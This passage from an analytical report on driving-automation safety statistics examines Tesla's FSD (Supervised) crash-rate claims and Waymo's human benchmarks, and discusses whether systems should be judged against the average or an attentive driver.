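| Arterial (main roads for through traffic) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 69% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Urban collector | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 50% fewer | 74% fewer |
| Local access | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 40% fewer | 71% fewer |

On arterial roads, the same miles driven with FSD on have either 69% or 90% fewer major collisions, depending on which Teslas they are compared with. The collision rate of the comparison cars is therefore either about 3 times or nearly 10 times as high. The 90% figure could be anywhere from 82% to 94%, because the older cars had only 23 major collisions and the cars with FSD on had 29.

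Tesla argues that its older cars are the most representative comparison with the average vehicle, because they are about as old and also lack modern safety features. Different definitions of a major collision complicate the crash rates that seem to support this. Older Teslas go 855,000 miles between crashes that deploy restraints, and the average vehicle goes 660,000 miles between crashes in which a vehicle is towed. On the rough correction above, the average vehicle goes about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, so the older Teslas would crash more than twice as often. Koopman saw another sign of a poor match in Tesla's original November 2025 figures. Off the highway, older Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions and the average vehicle went 505,000, a difference he thought could reflect better drivers, safer places or unreported crashes.

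Comparing FSD with an old car is still useful to someone deciding whether to replace one. This buyer gets the newer car's structure, automatic braking and driver assistance together, and may reasonably want to know their combined effect. It is the wrong comparison for an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on, or for a buyer choosing between a Tesla and another new car.

Tesla stretched the comparison with all American vehicles furthest when it claimed that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year in the United States. A Tesla policy manager sent this estimate and the sevenfold claim to Swedish officials in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. The estimate assumes that a Tesla on FSD replaces every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle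 it replaces. It equals more than 80% of American road deaths in 2024, and motorcyclists alone made up about 16% of those deaths. Tesla's safety report gives no death rate for FSD.

### Highway miles

Drivers use FSD more on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. In Tesla's 2025 data, highways accounted for 63.1% of the miles with FSD on and 45.7% of the miles in newer Teslas driven manually. This difference makes FSD look safer than manual driving even if it has no effect on crash risk.

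Suppose the crash rate is 1 on highways and 3 on all other roads, with or without FSD. The average rate with FSD on is then 0.631 × 1 + 0.369 × 3, or 1.74. For manual driving it is 0.457 × 1 + 0.543 × 3, or 2.09. FSD therefore appears to cut crashes by 17%, even though it doesn't change the crash rate on either type of road.

Over all roads, Tesla's data show 61% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD on than in newer Teslas driven manually, but the two groups drive different mixes of roads. If the manually driven cars had covered FSD's miles on each of the four types of road, at their own crash rate for each type, they would have had about 750 major collisions. The cars with FSD on had 382, or 49% fewer. Adjusting for road type therefore lowers the ratio of the manual crash rate to the FSD crash rate from 2.5 to about 2. Tesla deserves credit for publishing the figures that make this correction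 possible.

The European results show the same effect, but are based on far fewer crashes. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that European owners had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres with FSD on, while people driving Teslas manually with active safety features had 627 in 1.3 billion kilometres. Tesla's headline ratio of the manual collision rate to the FSD rate is 4.1, but the ratio is 5.1 on highways and 2.7 elsewhere. Adjusting for the types of road that FSD drivers used lowers the combined ratio to about 3.4. With only 12 collisions, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 6.5 because of chance alone. About a month earlier, IT之家 had reported six collisions in 65 million kilometres and a ratio of 5.2.

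Changes in where people use FSD also make its crash rate hard to compare over time. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If those roads have three times the crash rate of highways, the shift would raise FSD's overall rate by about 7% with no change in the software. The change in roads could therefore explain some of the rise in crash rate that Motorhead presents as evidence that the system has become less safe.

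### When drivers switch it on

Even on the same type of road, drivers choose when to use the system. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. Koopman says that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for humans. Difficult miles therefore tend to be counted as manual driving.

Tesla states this limitation in its European evidence. It says its fleet-wide studies do not control for factors including traffic, weather, time of day and the complexity of the situation, such as unprotected turns, merging in heavy traffic and construction zones. The company says readers should treat the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". But in the same document, it calls driving with FSD "demonstrably safer than manual driving", a stronger claim than this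 caveat allows.

The list also omits differences between drivers. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be more mature or live where the roads are better. He calculates that 6.4 billion lifetime miles divided among 2.9 million equipped American cars is only about 2,200 miles per car. Many owners have probably used the system little or not at all, so those who used it a lot may not resemble other Tesla owners.

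One of Tesla's studies partly addresses this problem by comparing lane changes only in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD, so the two groups contain the same kinds of cars and owners. On highways, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD on and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a reduction of 99%. For highway driving in general, Tesla reports a reduction of only 52% in minor collisions. Matching the owners does not account for when they choose to drive manually, and the much larger reduction for lane changes suggests that manual ones happen in harder circumstances, for example when a driver takes over to squeeze into a queue for an exit.

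For selection alone to explain the twofold advantage on similar roads, the miles on which drivers chose to use FSD would need to have about half the crash risk of other miles on the same type of road. That is a large difference, but it is possible, since bad weather, darkness and heavy traffic could all contribute, and the published data do not rule it out.

The change between 2024 and 2025 is better evidence that FSD itself makes some difference. In 2024, its major collision rate on roads other than highways was 26% below that of newer Teslas driven manually. In 2025 it was 55% below, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. Drivers also did a larger share of their FSD miles on these roads in 2025, which makes it less likely that the rate fell because they used FSD on easier roads. Tesla released a major new version of the software at the end of 2024, which is a plausible explanation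 for the drop. But the people using FSD may also have changed, as its mileage more than quadrupled. On highways the FSD rate rose by 17%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Crashes missing from the count

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla says this allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over, and it includes crashes where the system switches off just before impact. Federal rules require carmakers to report a crash if driver assistance was on within the previous 30 seconds. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so Tesla's window may leave out crashes that FSD helped cause.

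Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes fall between the two limits, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap between FSD and manual driving. At the manual rate for newer Teslas, the 4.4 billion miles in the February 2026 figures would have produced about 2,000 major collisions. Tesla counted 830, so a longer window would have to add about 1,170 to close the gap. Some of the added crashes would have nothing to do with FSD. For example, a driver might turn it off near home and hit another car 20 seconds later. A wide window helps NHTSA find defects, but it may not be right for calculating a crash rate.

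Tesla may also miss crashes that destroy the equipment that sends its data. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say in a letter to NHTSA of 16 June 2026 that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They cite Koopman for this and take their objections about airbags, vehicle age and the five-second window from Reuters, so the letter does not independently confirm any of these points. The missing crashes probably have little effect on the ratio for major collisions, but they matter much more for any claim about deaths. The US has well under one road death for every 100 vehicles in Tesla's national count, so even if Tesla missed every fatal crash, its total would change only slightly.

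### Whether other data can settle it

NHTSA collects reports of crashes with driver assistance on, but not the number of miles people drive with it, so its data cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. In a letter, Markey and Blumenthal urged the agency to require companies to report mileage, road type and the method behind any safety claim they make in public. They also complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential. According to the letter, NHTSA describes its reporting system as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare carmakers.

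Other makers of driver assistance publish even less comparable data. Koopman cites a claim by General Motors that Super Cruise had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. The claim leaves out every crash in which GM considers someone or something else to blame, so it is not a crash rate. At the highway rate for newer Teslas driven manually, cars would have about 150 major collisions over that distance, regardless of fault. Ford does not appear to publish a comparable rate for BlueCruise. Waymo compares its cars' airbag crashes with those of human drivers in the cities where it operates, but its cars have no supervising driver, so its results are weak evidence about Level 2 systems.

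### Phones on both sides of the ratio

Drivers on both sides of Tesla's comparison may be using their phones, including those supervising FSD. Tesla's safety report does not measure phone use in any of the groups, and the company does not list distraction as an uncontrolled factor.

Phone use has a small effect on the American average compared with the other problems. If it causes about 6% of crashes, as NHTSA estimates, the average driver would go about 702,000 miles between "major" collisions without phones, instead of 660,000, and Tesla's ratio would fall from 8 to 7.5. Removing all distraction, at 29% of crashes, would lower the ratio to 5.7. Both results assume that distraction accounts for the same share of towed-vehicle crashes as of crashes in general. Counting airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison changes the ratio far more than removing phone use does.

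In the comparison between Teslas, phone use could distort the result in either direction. Some drivers may switch FSD off to text because the cabin camera keeps warning them. Their crashes would then count as manual driving and make the system look better. If phone use causes 6% of major collisions in manual driving and none with FSD on, correcting for it would lower the ratio from 2.4 to about 2.3. Other drivers may text more when the car is steering, so phone use could have caused some of the 830 collisions with FSD on.

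The size of that second effect is unknown. Researchers estimated the risk of phone use from data on drivers who steered for themselves between 2010 and 2013, and supervising a car that steers itself is a different task. To measure the effect, researchers would need Tesla to report how often drivers used their phones before collisions and in ordinary driving, with the system on and off.

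## Matching the comparison group to the system's cars, roads and drivers

A fair benchmark counts the same kinds of crashes as the system's record, on the same kinds of roads, in similar cars with similar drivers. Researchers have come closest to this with Waymo's driverless taxis. Most find that the taxis have about two-thirds to nine-tenths fewer crashes or insurance claims than human drivers in the same cities, depending on what they count. A matching comparison group is harder to find for driver assistance, because owners choose to buy it, choose when to switch it on, and remain the drivers.

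### Counting the same crashes

Waymo has to report far more collisions to NHTSA than a human driver would report to the police. Until June 2025, the federal rules covered almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, found that Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel had 372 reported collisions in about 50 million miles on public roads between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a direct comparison would make Waymo's cars look 80% more dangerous.

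Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded damage to the cars' costly external sensors and counted every crash in which an airbag deployed. Only 64 of the 372 collisions qualified, even with the "maybe" cases included. Waymo's rate then falls to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%).

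Police involvement offers a rough check on these subjective judgements. The federal reports record it in 68% of the incidents that the researchers rated reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. Across all companies, about 180 of the study's 736 incidents had police involvement, similar to the 159 that the researchers rated reportable or "maybe", though the two groups only partly overlap.

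Waymo's researchers instead adjust the human crash rate for underreporting. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, as NHTSA estimates, the recorded rate is 68% of the true one, and dividing by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes but not for crashes that deploy an airbag, because nobody has estimated how many of those go unreported. The airbag comparison therefore probably understates the human crash rate slightly.

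Airbag deployment is still a better criterion than towing. The federal reports analysed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) include 159 crashes in which the other vehicle was towed and 791 in which only the automated car was towed, although the automated car is usually the one that gets hit. Companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight.

### Matching the streets

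*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Its human crash rate comes from police records and state mileage estimates for the same places, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. Of the 11 crash types studied, crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction relative to the human rate.

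Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

The table gives injury crashes per million miles in four of the cities. The fourth column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, so that it can be compared with the IIHS figures in the last column, which cover 2021 to 2024.

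| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Same benchmark, reported crashes only | Human benchmark of Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The result depends heavily on which city's human drivers are used for comparison. For the same driving, Waymo's cars would have 65% fewer injury crashes if compared only with human drivers in Phoenix, and 90% fewer if compared only with those in San Francisco.

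The two human benchmarks agree closely for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, because federal mileage estimates cover whole urban areas. Waymo's taxis drove mainly in the dense city during the study period, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use. This mismatch between the IIHS benchmark area and where the taxis drove probably helps explain why the IIHS researchers found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35% lower in San Francisco but 76% lower in Phoenix.

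Police practice may also contribute. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area and 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that fewer minor crashes get into the San Francisco records. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower, although that figure comes from only five Waymo crashes.

Waymo's benchmark matches location more closely. The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes the crash and mileage data that others need to repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a useful check because it uses a different method, though it also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

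Some differences remain in both comparisons. Crash rates are higher late at night, but human mileage estimates are not broken down by hour. Waymo had 41% of its police-reportable crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If the taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the human benchmark is too low and understates the taxis' advantage.

Empty cars have the opposite effect. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 reportable crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. A car with driver assistance always has a driver in it, so its maker cannot expect the same benefit.

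### Matching the cars

Waymo's cars are fairly new, while its main benchmark includes passenger vehicles of every age. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addresses this difference using insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury against Waymo's cars. That is 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for all human drivers in the same regions, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021.

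These percentages imply that average drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims over the distance, and drivers of recent cars about 64. Waymo had nine, far fewer than either group, so its newer cars explain little of its advantage. The injury result is less certain because there were only two claims. The true reduction compared with all drivers could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

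The second benchmark also gives a rough estimate of the difference a newer car makes, about 14% fewer property-damage claims. Part of that difference may be due to the people who buy newer cars. Liability claims leave out injuries to the driver who caused the crash, so they miss much of the benefit of a newer car's stronger structure. The difference could be larger for other outcomes, so it would be a mistake to apply the 14% to Tesla's airbag figures.

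Insurance data have matching problems too. Insurers often have to estimate how far their customers drive. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) raised this objection to an earlier version of the Swiss Re study. Insurers also set prices largely by where customers live, but customers crash in other places as well.

Researchers can also build a benchmark of recent cars from police records, but federal mileage estimates do not separate cars by age. Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, solved a similar problem by multiplying the number of registered cars of each age by their average annual mileage. For example, if 10 million three-year-old cars average 13,000 miles each, they cover 130 billion miles, and if 390,000 of them crash, their rate is 3 per million miles. Doing this for each model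 year and weighting the results to match the ages of Tesla's cars would remove most of the vehicle-age error in Tesla's national comparison, but it would not account for differences in price or size.

### Matching the drivers

A driverless taxi mostly replaces a ride-hail driver, who may drive better or worse than the average motorist. The University of Michigan produced a benchmark for ride-hail drivers from leased cars in San Francisco. As Chen and Shladover describe it, the researchers combined data from 1,149 cars driven more than five million miles in total with a Virginia Tech study of 89 cars. They estimated one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles.

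That is 27 times the police-reported rate for the San Francisco area in the IIHS study, largely because the sensors and cameras picked up minor bumps that nobody would report. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that has since closed, used the Michigan figure to claim 65% fewer collisions in its first million driverless miles, which implies about 23 collisions. Compared with the police-reported rate, those 23 would have made Cruise look more than nine times as dangerous as human drivers. Even a benchmark based on comparable drivers is useful only if it counts the same kinds of crashes as the system's record.

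Chen and Shladover think the Michigan estimate may be too high. It may include some crashes twice where records from the two studies did not match exactly, and it uses the higher of two possible rates for the city. Either error would make Cruise look better compared with human drivers.

Their own comparison used Uber trips in San Francisco in 2020. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than Uber's drivers, Cruise's had a higher one, and automated test cars with a human supervisor had about the same. They considered the samples too small to show which was safer. The Uber mileage covers only trips that began and ended in the city, while the crashes include any that happened there, which would make Uber's drivers look somewhat worse than they were.

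### Comparing types of crash without mileage

Even without mileage data, NHTSA's reports on driver assistance could show whether assisted cars have an unusual mix of crashes. Jang did this for automated driving systems, comparing 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the incidents into the categories NHTSA uses for human crashes, based on the companies' descriptions.

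Two differences held up under every definition of a reportable crash. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were also much less common (0.19 to 0.56 times). In rear-end crashes, the driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

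The rear-end result is relevant to phone use because, in the naturalistic study by Owens and colleagues, handling a phone was linked most strongly to crashes into the car in front. Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern in crash rates. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles, whose drivers may be texting, ran into them only 40% less often.

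The language model chose the right type of crash in only 74% of the cases that Jang could check. Its answers tended to follow the companies' framing of who hit whom, so Jang took the rear-end result from other fields in the reports. A more important limit is that the method measures only the mix of crashes, which would stay the same if a system doubled every type of crash. For driver assistance, the method could show whether collisions with stopped vehicles, like the two fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, make up an unusually large share of assisted cars' crashes, but not whether those cars crash more overall.

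### Why driver assistance is harder to match

The human benchmarks for Waymo leave out freeways, where people use driver assistance most, so a maker of driver assistance cannot use them unchanged. It would need a similar benchmark for highways. Building one is feasible, but matching the drivers is much harder.

Owners of cars with driver assistance can afford a fairly new car and often a paid extra. They may be older, richer and more cautious than the average driver, or more interested in technology and more willing to take risks with it. If these owners already crash 30% less than average when driving without assistance, a system with no effect will appear to prevent 30% of crashes. Public crash and mileage data do not record income or caution, so researchers cannot correct for them.

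Owners also decide when to use the system, and they can drive the difficult miles themselves. Waymo's figures include every mile its cars drive without a human driver.

Even if the comparison group matched the system's owners and roads perfectly, the system's crash record would still depend partly on the humans supervising it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) distinguishes Waymo's results from those of systems such as Super Cruise and BlueCruise for this reason, noting that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A crash rate from attentive owners may not hold for later buyers, even in the same cars on the same roads.

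### Designs that control for the driver

Comparing the same people with the system on and off removes the effect of lasting differences between owners, but not the effect of their choosing when to use it. Making the system available only on randomly chosen days would solve this, and randomizing phone use would solve the same problem there, but crashes are so rare that the experiment would have to be large.

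Newer Teslas driven manually go about 2.2 million miles between major collisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a system that halves the collision rate, researchers would need roughly 70 collisions, or about 200 million miles of driving. That is 17,000 owners driving 12,000 miles each for a year, and the trial would need more owners if they left the system off for part of the time on the days it was available. Such a trial would be hard for any university to run, but manageable for a carmaker whose customers drive billions of miles with the system on.

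Another design compares cars of the same model with and without driver assistance and counts all crashes, whether or not the system was on, so owners' choices about when to use it do not bias the comparison. Insurance records suit this design. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studies insurance losses by make and model (Teoh, 2019, *Driving Automation Research Program*). Auto insurers fund both organisations. In 2024, HLDI and IIHS compared BMW and Nissan models with and without partial automation and found little evidence that it prevented crashes.

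This design dilutes any effect, so a system could prevent crashes even if the study finds little evidence of a benefit. Suppose drivers use a system for 20% of their miles, mostly on highways, and 10% of their crashes would normally happen on those miles. If the system prevents half of those crashes, total claims fall by 5%. A difference that small is easy to miss, and other features that carmakers sell in the same package, such as better headlights, could produce it on their own.

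The buyers may differ too, since some people pay for the feature and others choose the cheaper version of the same car. Researchers can test for this by comparing crash rates on slow local streets, where few people use highway assistance. If the equipped cars also crash less there, something other than the system is probably responsible. A carmaker could avoid the problem by releasing a new system to randomly chosen owners a few months before the rest.

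### Adjusting phone use for the owners' ages

When researchers know how a system's drivers differ from the average, they can reweight the benchmark to match. The national roadside survey, NOPUS, gives the share of drivers in each age group who were handling a device in 2024. If, hypothetically, 5% of a car's drivers were under 25, 75% were aged 25 to 69, and 20% were 70 or over, researchers would weight the survey's figures by those percentages.

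| Age group | Handling a device | Share of this car's drivers | Rate × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 8.7% | 5% | 0.44% |
| 25 to 69 | 4.4% | 75% | 3.30% |
| 70 and over | 1.2% | 20% | 0.24% |
| All | | 100% | 4.0% |

If these people behaved like others of their age, 4.0% of them would be handling a device at an average moment, compared with 4.5% of drivers nationally. A maker that found 4.2% of its drivers handling a phone could call this better than the national average, although it would be slightly worse than expected for their ages. Both 4.0% and 4.2% are within the survey's margin of error for the national rate (3.7% to 5.4%), so neither conclusion would be secure.

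The adjustment has almost no effect on the crash benchmark. If phone use multiplies the crash rate by 1.8, handling a device 4.5% of the time raises a driver's overall rate by 3.6%, and handling one 4.0% of the time raises it by 3.2%. The benchmark therefore falls by about 0.4%. Weighting the human crash rate itself by age is more important, because age also affects crash risk for reasons unrelated to phones.

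Adjusting for several traits at once is harder. Device handling also varies with passengers and location, but NHTSA publishes rates for each trait separately, not for combinations such as 70-year-olds driving alone in cities. Multiplying the separate differences together would assume that driving alone changes the rate of device handling by the same proportion for a 20-year-old as for a 70-year-old, and we can't check that from the published figures.

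NOPUS observers see cars stopped at intersections in daylight, while highways made up 63% of the miles that Teslas drove with FSD (Supervised) on in North America in 2025. Reweighting can't correct for this difference, because it only changes the balance between groups that observers saw, and they saw nobody travelling at highway speed. Phone sensors cover moving cars, but a maker that used their data as its benchmark would mostly be comparing its customers with insurance customers who had a financial reason to leave their phones alone.

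## Whether the standard should be the average driver or an attentive one

Even a comparison group that matches a system's cars, roads and owners will include people who text at the wheel. Whether to exclude them depends on the purpose of the comparison. The average driver is the better standard for predicting whether crashes will fall when people of all kinds switch to a system, but an attentive driver is better for someone who already drives carefully. Lawmakers have chosen something close to the attentive standard for cars that drive themselves. That standard also suits driver assistance better, because a system's crash record already reflects the attention of the person supervising it.

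### The case for the average

A new system replaces driving as people actually do it, including while using their phones. Preventing a crash does the same good whether the driver would have been texting or just unlucky. If a system crashes 20% less often than the average driver and takes over a representative sample of everyone's driving, crashes on those miles will fall by 20%.

Waiting for better systems can also do harm. Waymo (2020) cites a study by RAND, an American think tank, in explaining how it decides that its cars are ready for the road. RAND estimated that delaying automated cars until they are far safer than humans could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over many years. The same reasoning applies to driver assistance only if these systems prevent crashes, and IIHS has found little evidence that they do.

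The argument also depends on which drivers switch to the system. Suppose everyone drives the same distance, 20% of drivers crash at three times the average rate, and the other 80% crash at half the average rate. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. Suppose also that a new system crashes at 0.8 times the average rate, whoever uses it.

| Who switches to the system | Overall crash rate afterwards |
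|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 0.80 |
| Only the riskier 20% | 0.56 |
| Only the safer 80% | 1.24 |

If only the safer drivers switch to the system, crashes rise by 24% even though it is better than the average driver, because each of those who switch will have 60% more crashes than before. The average is therefore the right standard for total crashes only when the people who adopt a system resemble drivers in general, and buyers of expensive new cars may not.

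### The median driver

In that example, 80% of drivers are safer than the average, and the median driver crashes at half the average rate. Real crash rates are skewed in the same direction. Naturalistic driving research has found that a minority of drivers accounts for much of the risk, though chance makes the risk look more concentrated than it is. A system that only just beats the average is therefore probably more dangerous than the median driver.

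The median driver's crash rate is an appealing standard because a reckless minority has little effect on it, but it is very hard to measure. On the National Safety Council's figures, a driver is in a crash of some kind about once every 141,000 miles, or roughly once in 12 years at 12,000 miles a year. Most people have no crashes in any given year, so the median recorded rate is zero. Researchers would have to estimate each person's underlying risk from near-crashes or driving style. The median also leaves out the harm that the worst drivers do, so researchers cannot use it to predict how many crashes a system will prevent in total.

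Many people believe they drive better than average, and most drivers in the AAA Foundation's 2025 survey believed this about how they handle distractions. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, concludes that most people may therefore not accept a self-driving car that is only "safer than a human driver."

This belief is more reasonable than it sounds, because most drivers can be safer than the average when a minority causes many of the crashes, as in the example above, although most cannot be safer than the median. Surveys of this kind can indicate what people will accept, but they are poor evidence of who would benefit, because a driver who texts often and thinks it does no harm may turn down a system that would make them safer.

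### The case for an attentive driver

Holding a phone while driving is illegal in Britain and in many American states. A manufacturer that compares its system with the average driver gets credit partly for doing better than people who break this law, and the more of them there are, the better the system looks. If the average driver's crash rate is 1 and phone use causes 6% of crashes, doubling the crashes caused by phone use would raise that rate to 1.06. A system whose rate stayed at 0.8 would go from having 20% fewer crashes than the average driver to having about 25% fewer. If the police instead stopped all phone use, the system's advantage would shrink.

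Pedestrians and other road users are also entitled to expect that drivers are watching the road. A driver who hits a pedestrian while texting cannot excuse it by pointing out that the average driver sometimes texts, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to use that excuse for its product.

The main objection to using an attentive driver as the standard is that nobody drives attentively all the time. Suppose a regulator refuses a system that crashes at 0.8 times the average driver's rate because an attentive driver would crash at 0.7 times that rate. If the system would have replaced a representative sample of driving, those miles will have 25% more crashes than they would have had with it. This is a strong objection to making the attentive driver the only test for approval, but a much weaker one to telling buyers how a system compares with careful driving.

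### Rescaling the average

The difference between the two standards can be calculated from estimates that phone use causes about 6% of crashes and distraction of every kind about 29%. If the average crash rate is 1, the rate is 0.94 without the crashes caused by phone use and 0.71 without those caused by any distraction. Dividing a system's crash rate by 0.94 compares it with a driver who doesn't use a phone, and dividing it by 0.71 compares it with one who is never distracted. The table shows these comparisons for a system with a rate of 0.8, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty in the two estimates.

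| Human driver | Crash rate | Crashes with the system, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 20% fewer |
| Average, without phone use | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.98) | 15% fewer (12% to 18% fewer) |
| Average, without any distraction | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.84) | 13% more (5% fewer to 29% more) |

The system performs better than the average driver, with or without a phone, but on the central estimate it performs worse than an undistracted driver. That last result is uncertain, because the system would perform slightly better than an undistracted driver if distraction caused only 16% of crashes, the low end of the range.

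These figures assume that phone use and other distractions cause the crashes that the estimates attribute to them. They also assume that the 0.8 comes from comparing the same kinds of crashes, roads, cars and drivers. Finally, they assume that the estimates, which come from mostly minor crashes filmed between 2010 and 2013, hold for the crashes the system's maker counts. If the maker counts only crashes in which an airbag deploys, distraction may cause a larger or smaller share of them.

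The calculation also assumes that drivers who give up the phone don't replace it with a worse distraction. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of naturalistic data which found that drivers who were not on the phone were more likely to be doing other distracting things. The 0.94 figure accounts for much of this, because NHTSA's estimate compares phone use with ordinary driving, including its other distractions. Few real drivers match the 0.71 figure, which describes someone who never eats, looks at the scenery or chats with a passenger while driving.

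The driver at 0.71 is undistracted but still drives drunk, sleepy or too fast as often as the average driver. A driver who was also sober, rested and law-abiding would have an even lower rate, but because these causes overlap, it is hard to say how much lower.

The choice of standard matters only for systems with crash rates between about 0.71, the rate for an undistracted driver, and 1, the rate for the average driver. Waymo's reported crash rates are far below that range. For FSD (Supervised), the best available comparison is with newer Teslas that people drive themselves on the same mix of roads. It shows 49% fewer major collisions with the system, a rate of 0.51, which is 28% below the undistracted driver's rate and so would meet the stricter standard. However, if drivers' choices about when to switch the system on account for half of the apparent advantage, the true rate is about 0.75,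 and the system beats the average Tesla driver but not an undistracted one.

Comparing a driver-assistance system with the average driver can also credit the system for its users' own attention. Suppose a system prevents no crashes, but everyone who uses it watches the road as the rules require. Their crash rate would be 0.71 times the average, so the system would appear to prevent 29% of crashes. If the driver monitoring made these people attentive, the benefit is real, though a carmaker could provide it just as well by leaving the camera on during manual driving. If they would have been attentive anyway, there is no benefit. Comparing them with attentive drivers removes the error, because the system would then appear to prevent no crashes.

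### Modelling an attentive driver

Engineers can also build a simulated attentive driver and compare its performance with the system's in the same emergencies. In 2020, Waymo considered several human standards for its driverless cars. It thought an ordinary driving test was too easy because the examiner checks only basic skills in normal traffic. It also rejected comparison with "drivers at their worst", because a computer cannot get drunk or tired and would pass automatically. Waymo settled on "a nominal safe driver's behavior in certain situations", which it estimated from naturalistic driving data, but it kept the details of its tests secret.

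Two years later, the company published a more exact version called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone brakes or swerves. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), the simulated driver is never sleepy or drunk and is always watching the road ahead.

The hardest part is deciding how quickly such a driver would react. In a laboratory, the researcher can turn on a light and time the response, but on the road, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out, there is often no clear moment to start the clock. Waymo's researchers start it when something first contradicts the driver's expectations. For example, someone following another car expects it to keep moving. Then its brake lights come on and it begins to look bigger, adding to the evidence that it is stopping hard.

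Analysts watch recordings of real crashes and near-crashes and mark when this surprising evidence begins and ends. They then fit a statistical model that predicts the response time from the time between the two. When the car in front brakes suddenly, this interval is short and the driver reacts quickly, but the driver takes longer when the car slows gradually. A fixed reaction time would make people seem too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones.

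Once it reacts, the simulated driver takes a little over a quarter of a second to build up to a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared. Braking this way, a car travelling at 45 miles an hour stops in about 27 metres. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds at the same speed covers 40 metres before starting to react, so looking at the road can matter more than braking well.

The model can brake in a straight line or brake while swerving left or right. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) uses the best result of the three. This makes the standard a little harder to meet, since a real person has to pick one option without knowing how it will turn out.

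Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, and the researchers kept the 72 that suited Waymo's cars and maps. They then replaced the human drivers, one at a time, with a simulation of Waymo's system. In 52 cases, the system replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, and it avoided every collision by not making that move.

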